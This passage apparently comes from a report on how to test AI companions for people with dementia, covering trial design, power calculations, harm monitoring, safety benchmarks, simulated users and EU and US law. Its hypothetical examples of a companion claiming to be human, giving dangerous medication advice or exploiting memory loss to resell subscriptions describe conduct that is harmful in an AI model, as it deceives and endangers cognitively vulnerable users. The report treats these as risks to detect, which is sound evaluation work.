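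The phone calls could follow I-CONECT, the trial of human conversation that the AI-CONECT chatbot imitates. *Targeting Socially Isolated Older Adults* (Dodge, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that interviewers held half-hour conversations with isolated people aged 75 and over, four times a week for six months. The control group had only a brief weekly phone check-in, so the trial compared frequent conversation with very little and cannot show whether the conversation partner has to be human.

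Matching the length of the calls to the time residents spend talking to the companion is difficult, because they can talk to it at any hour. Researchers could run a small pilot to measure how long residents talk to it, then set the length of the calls accordingly.

### The main outcome

Since the maker claims that the companion improves mood, the main outcome should be depressive symptoms after 12 weeks. A blinded assessor interviews the resident and rates the symptoms after a colleague has put the speaker out of sight. Some residents will still reveal their group by mentioning the companion. The assessor should therefore guess the resident's group after each visit, and the researchers should publish how often the guesses were right. Carers know which group a resident is in, so the assessor should score carers' reports separately.

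Researchers should also record engagement, such as minutes of conversation and days of use, but never as the main outcome. For example, the long sessions with GPT-3.5 in long-term care did not show that anyone was better off.

The researchers should also register one main outcome before the first resident joins. If a trial measures twelve independent outcomes and the companion affects none of them, the trial still has a 46% chance of producing at least one statistically significant result.

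### How many people the trial needs

The power of a trial is its chance of finding a statistically significant difference if the true effect has a given size. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where d is the effect size. Because d is squared, an effect half as large takes four times as many people to detect.

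No chatbot trial provides a good estimate of the effect size d for people with dementia, so planning figures have to come, by analogy, from studies of robots. Two useful figures are 0.61, the effect of PARO's robotic features on how much residents looked at the seal, and 0.20, Kim and Jeon's average effect on depression.

The formula assumes that researchers randomise each person separately. In supported housing, residents may talk to each other's speakers, so a cluster trial, which randomises whole sites, makes more sense. With 15 people per site and the correlation of 0.068 from the Australian trial's staff questionnaire, the sample has to be 1 + (15 − 1) × 0.068 = 1.95 times as large, a factor called the design effect.

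| Effect size to detect | People per group, randomised individually | People per group, randomised by site | Sites per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 (looking at a robot) | 42 | 82 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 174 | 340 | 23 |
| 0.2 (depression) | 392 | 765 | 51 |

A maker that plans its trial around engagement might recruit 42 people per group. If the companion's true effect on mood is 0.2 standard deviations, the trial has only about a 15% chance of detecting it, even with individual randomisation. The confidence interval would extend about 0.43 standard deviations in each direction, so a finding of "no significant difference in mood" would be compatible with a worthwhile benefit or with harm. A significant benefit would require an estimate of at least 0.43, more than twice the true effect.

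A trial needs fewer participants if they live in separate private homes, because researchers can then randomise them individually and need only 392 per group. Adjusting for each person's starting depression score also reduces the required sample, by about 36% if starting and final scores have a correlation of 0.6.

The usual-care and phone-call groups can be smaller if researchers accept that they will detect only larger differences. If the companion and scripted-programme groups have 51 sites each, the other two groups need only 15 sites each to detect a difference of 0.3 from the companion. The trial would then need 132 sites and 1,980 people, nearly five times as many people as the Australian trial enrolled. That would be too expensive for most university teams, but public agencies that already pay for companion robots could run such a trial as part of a rollout by randomly choosing which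 sites receive the companion first.

### Removing the companion and counting human contact

After 12 weeks, the researchers should remove the companion from a randomly chosen half of the sites that have it and assess everyone again eight weeks later. Residents should know the removal date from the start. If residents who lose the companion end up more depressed than those in usual care, that is evidence of dependence. With the numbers above, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.33 or larger. Residents who want the companion back should be able to have it after the last assessment.

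Researchers should also count visits and calls with friends and relatives before, during and after the 12 weeks. They could use visitors' books, phone records (with permission) and a weekly call to a relative. Detecting a change in contact would require a large sample. In Murayama and Takase's trial, the confidence interval for monthly contacts extended nearly 8 contacts either side of the estimate. If contact varies as much among people with dementia, a trial with 765 people per group would narrow this to about 2.3, enough to detect a loss of one contact in ten.

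They should record staff time as well, and treat any cut in staff visits because of the companion as one of its effects.

### Dissent, harms and stopping

People with mild dementia can often consent for themselves, but their capacity to do so may decline during a trial, so researchers should check each week that participants still want the smart speaker. They should count refusals separately from absences. If a resident praises the speaker to a visitor but keeps it unplugged, staff should treat this as possible dissent.

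The harm log should record falls, hospital admissions, distress and lost money in every group, because these also happen to people without a companion. For the two groups with speakers, it should also record what the speaker said. Software can flag conversations about medicines, money, self-harm or leaving home, and any in which the companion claims to be human. A nurse should read the flagged conversations within a day, and a random sample of the rest because the software will miss some. Thongbue Wongbandue's family read his chats with Meta's chatbot only the day after he left to meet it. Residents must agree to this monitoring beforehand, and some will reasonably refuse to take part because of it.

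The researchers should write the stopping rules before the trial starts. For example, they could switch off every companion if any companion's reply contributes to a serious injury, or if a resident acts on advice that could have caused one. A monitoring committee independent of the companion's maker would decide whether to restart. The committee should also compare serious harms between groups at fixed dates and stop the trial if they are clearly more common with the companion. It should not stop the trial early because of good results in the first few weeks, when the companion is still new. With the PARO seal, most of the extra pleasure seen in week 1 had disappeared by week 5.

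Even a trial of this size can miss rare harms. If the companion seriously harms one user in 1,000, there is a 47% chance that none of the 765 people in its group will be affected. At the same rate, it would seriously harm about 100 of 100,000 customers.

### When the model changes during the trial

Many companions depend on a model that another company runs and can update or withdraw. The simplest solution is to use one version throughout the study, with a contract that guarantees access to it until the last assessment. If no provider will agree to this, the researchers can use an open-weight model, which they can download and run themselves. They should also keep the same safety filters, voice settings and instructions defining the companion's character, since changing any of these can change the conversation. The companion's memory of each resident will still grow, as it is meant to in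 the product being tested.

If an update can't wait, for instance because the companion has given dangerous advice, the researchers should log the date and the change, and repeat the tests that the companion passed before the trial. If the update is not urgent, they can randomise which sites get it first to separate its effect from the progress of dementia.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI medical devices file a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the maker will test them. In slides on generative AI for mental health, FDA (2025) asked how specific such a plan can be, given the nature of the technology. Researchers could write a similar plan for a trial. They might allow corrections to medical information, for example, but treat a new voice or more frequent prompts as a new companion that needs its own trial.

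### Scripted tests before release

Before anyone with dementia uses the companion, its maker should look for the dangerous failures that can be found without human participants. The simplest method is to give the model fixed prompts and score its replies.

Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GrandGuard*, built a benchmark of this kind for older adults. It covers 50 types of risk, based on 25 incident reports, 1,000 posts from an online elder care forum, and six earlier studies. A reply counts as safe only if it acknowledges the age-related risk and avoids helping with the dangerous action. If an older person asks how to repair a ceiling light alone in the dark, a safe reply mentions the danger of falling and suggests waiting for help.

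In one study, ten models answered the same 500 risky prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied safely to 89.8%, GPT-5.1 to 56.2% and GPT-4.1 Mini to 22.6%. Newer models have since replaced the best of these, but the differences show why developers have to test the particular model they use.

Several models failed more than half of the prompts, but many of these failures were partial. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 55.0% of the prompts, with 39.6% of its replies meeting only one of the two criteria and 15.4% meeting neither. A reply that advises against climbing the ladder but doesn't mention age could therefore count as unsafe. This strict standard may also reward patronising replies to older people who are capable of changing a light.

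Detecting a risk did not guarantee a safe reply. When asked to classify the prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 95.2% of them unsafe, yet it replied safely to only 45.0%. Adding a step that identified the risk and gave the model safety instructions raised the share of safe replies to 88.8%. The maker of a voice companion could add a similar step, but would have to check that it doesn't cause long pauses or needless refusals.

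The benchmark has other weaknesses. Language models wrote many of the prompts, and GPT-5.1 and a Gemini 2.5 model first judged the replies, although the benchmark also tested models from both families. Researchers settled the judges' disagreements but might have missed errors that both made. In a separate check, 60 online participants mostly agreed with the safety labels. Fan, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test voice or longer conversations and that ratings from older adults would be useful. These gaps matter for people with dementia, because a companion may answer a question well at first but badly when they ask it for the sixth time.

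*ADRD-Bench* (2026) has 1,352 questions on Alzheimer's disease and related dementias from seven existing datasets, plus a set on caregiving. A model can answer questions about dementia correctly and still respond badly to a frightened person. Fan, Yang and colleagues cite two 2025 benchmarks for younger users, Safe-Child-LLM and YouthSafe, as well as AccessEval, which tests for bias about disability.

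These text benchmarks don't test whether the companion can understand the speech of a person with dementia. Chan and colleagues recommend testing speech recognition on slurred speech. The maker should also test long pauses, since some people in the Co-STAR study took almost three seconds to answer the robot.

### Simulated users and expert review

The maker can also use a language model to simulate the user. The model might be instructed to act as if it has forgotten what it heard two minutes ago, lose track of a sentence, or insist that the carer has stolen its purse. The maker could then run thousands of long conversations overnight without risk to anyone, and look for real faults, such as the companion telling a simulated user to take a second dose of medicine.

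Finding no problems in tests with simulated users is much less informative than finding some, because simulated users may be easier to talk to than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulated users gave consistently more positive feedback, and more capable models did not necessarily simulate users more realistically. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large difference between real users and 24 simulators in coding and writing tasks.

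Testing assistants with more realistic user simulators can expose problems that don't appear with polite ones. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a review, describes work by Naous and colleagues in which assistants performed substantially worse with simulators trained on real conversations. The review also cites a study by Seshadri and colleagues in which simulators imitated some demographic and dialect groups less accurately than others.

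None of these comparisons appears to have focused on people with dementia. *An Interactive LLM-Based Simulator for Dementia-Related Activities of Daily Living* (2026) applies the method to everyday activities, but a believable simulation of someone making tea may not predict well how that person would talk to a companion. To check whether a simulator can, researchers could record people with mild dementia as they use the scripted programme and compare their pauses, repetitions and misunderstandings with the simulator's. They should then test whether companions that fail more often with the simulator also fail more often with real people.

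Experts can notice problems that automatic scoring misses. A dementia nurse may recognise that a factually correct reply would frighten someone, and people with dementia can judge whether the companion talks down to them. But these reviewers can read only a sample of the conversations. If 1% of conversations contain a serious error, a random sample of 200 has a 13% chance of containing none.

Experts could also test the companion on real speech, including pauses and confusion. While a resident talks to a human caller, the companion drafts replies that neither of them hears, and experts rate the drafts later. However, the resident responds only to the caller, so this method can't show how a conversation with the companion would develop.

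### What the law requires in December 2026

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act has prohibited AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they materially distort a person's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the ban applies whether distorting behaviour is the system's objective or only its effect, so a maker can break the rule without intending to. EPR, a network of disability service providers, notes that the guidelines specifically mention exploiting cognitive limitations.

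*Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, stresses that a system is prohibited only if it meets all the conditions. An AI companion that used a woman's memory loss to sell her the same subscription repeatedly could well meet them, but one that gave her wrong information about her medication probably would not, because it made a mistake rather than exploiting her.

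The guidelines also allow "lawful persuasion". According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a system is likely to qualify if it is transparent, supports free and informed consent, and follows other relevant laws. This standard is hard to apply to someone who cannot understand the information. Article 5(1)(b) also doesn't require a trial before sale.

California's SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires operators to have a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm and to refer users at risk to crisis services. Operators must also disclose that a chatbot is not human if a "reasonable person" would be misled. This test leaves a gap for people with dementia, who may believe a chatbot is human when most people would not. The law has extra rules for minors but none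 for cognitively impaired adults. From July 2027, operators must report their crisis referrals to the state each year. Anyone injured by a violation can already sue.

The law exempts some stand-alone voice assistants, but only if they neither sustain a relationship nor tend to produce emotional responses in the user. The law would therefore probably apply to a companion that remembers its owner.

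A newer Californian law, SB 1119, goes further for children. Operators whose chatbots are open to children will have to assess the risks before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, and undergo independent audits (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). The law will also limit how long minors can talk to chatbots, according to Lecher (2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the new duties start that July. A legislature could extend the risk assessments and audits to products sold for people with dementia, though neither would show whether a product helps.

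The FDA has not yet set a policy specifically for generative AI devices. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* reports that the agency does not appear to have authorised any for sale, although it gave one patient-facing application a breakthrough designation in March 2026. That designation can speed up review but is not an approval.

In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which states that it is not guidance, even in draft. Comments closed on 19 October, and the agency received hundreds, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), formal policy could take months or years, and FDA's paper leaves open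 which AI functions count as medical devices.

The amount of evidence a maker needs may therefore depend on what it claims. A companion advertised as a treatment for depression in dementia would probably be a medical device and need FDA review. A companion advertised only as good company may avoid review, even though the same residents would have the same conversations with it.

### Whether trials are too slow

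Each resident would take part in the trial for 20 weeks, and recruiting 132 sites could take a year or more. The maker might replace the model several times before the results appeared. A critic could reasonably argue that the trial would evaluate a product that was no longer available, while lonely people waited for a better one.

A maker could instead release the companion in stages. Twenty residents might use it with a facilitator present, then 200 with daily review of their conversations, and then thousands. The maker would repeat its tests before releasing each update and keep monitoring real conversations afterward. FDA is considering a similar trade-off. In a discussion paper quoted in Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026), the agency asks whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" in return for more monitoring after release. Innolitics' *FDA Releases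 Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* lists repeated benchmarking, clinician review of sampled outputs and checks for changes in performance as possible forms of monitoring. It adds that not every device would need a prospective study.

This approach is good at catching errors in what the companion says, and every maker should use it. It is much worse at showing whether the companion improves users' lives. People with dementia decline over time, so if users are more depressed after a year, the maker can't tell from its own records whether the companion slowed the decline or contributed to it. The first volunteers may also have milder symptoms and more helpful families than later customers.

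The maker can combine staged release with a randomised trial by randomising which sites receive the companion first while supplies are limited. The large trial doesn't have to be repeated for every update. Once that trial has shown that the companion helps, the maker can randomise existing users to the old or new version and have blinded assessors interview them by phone. Detecting a difference of 0.2 would take 392 people per group with individual randomisation, which is feasible for a company with thousands of customers. Only a major change, such as making the companion start conversations far more often, would require a new trial against the scripted programme.

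Without a comparison group, evaluators who rely on monitoring can mistake a loss of human contact for success. For example, a daughter who used to phone her mother every evening may start phoning only on Sundays because the AI companion keeps her mother busy. The maker's records would show longer conversations and no dangerous replies.
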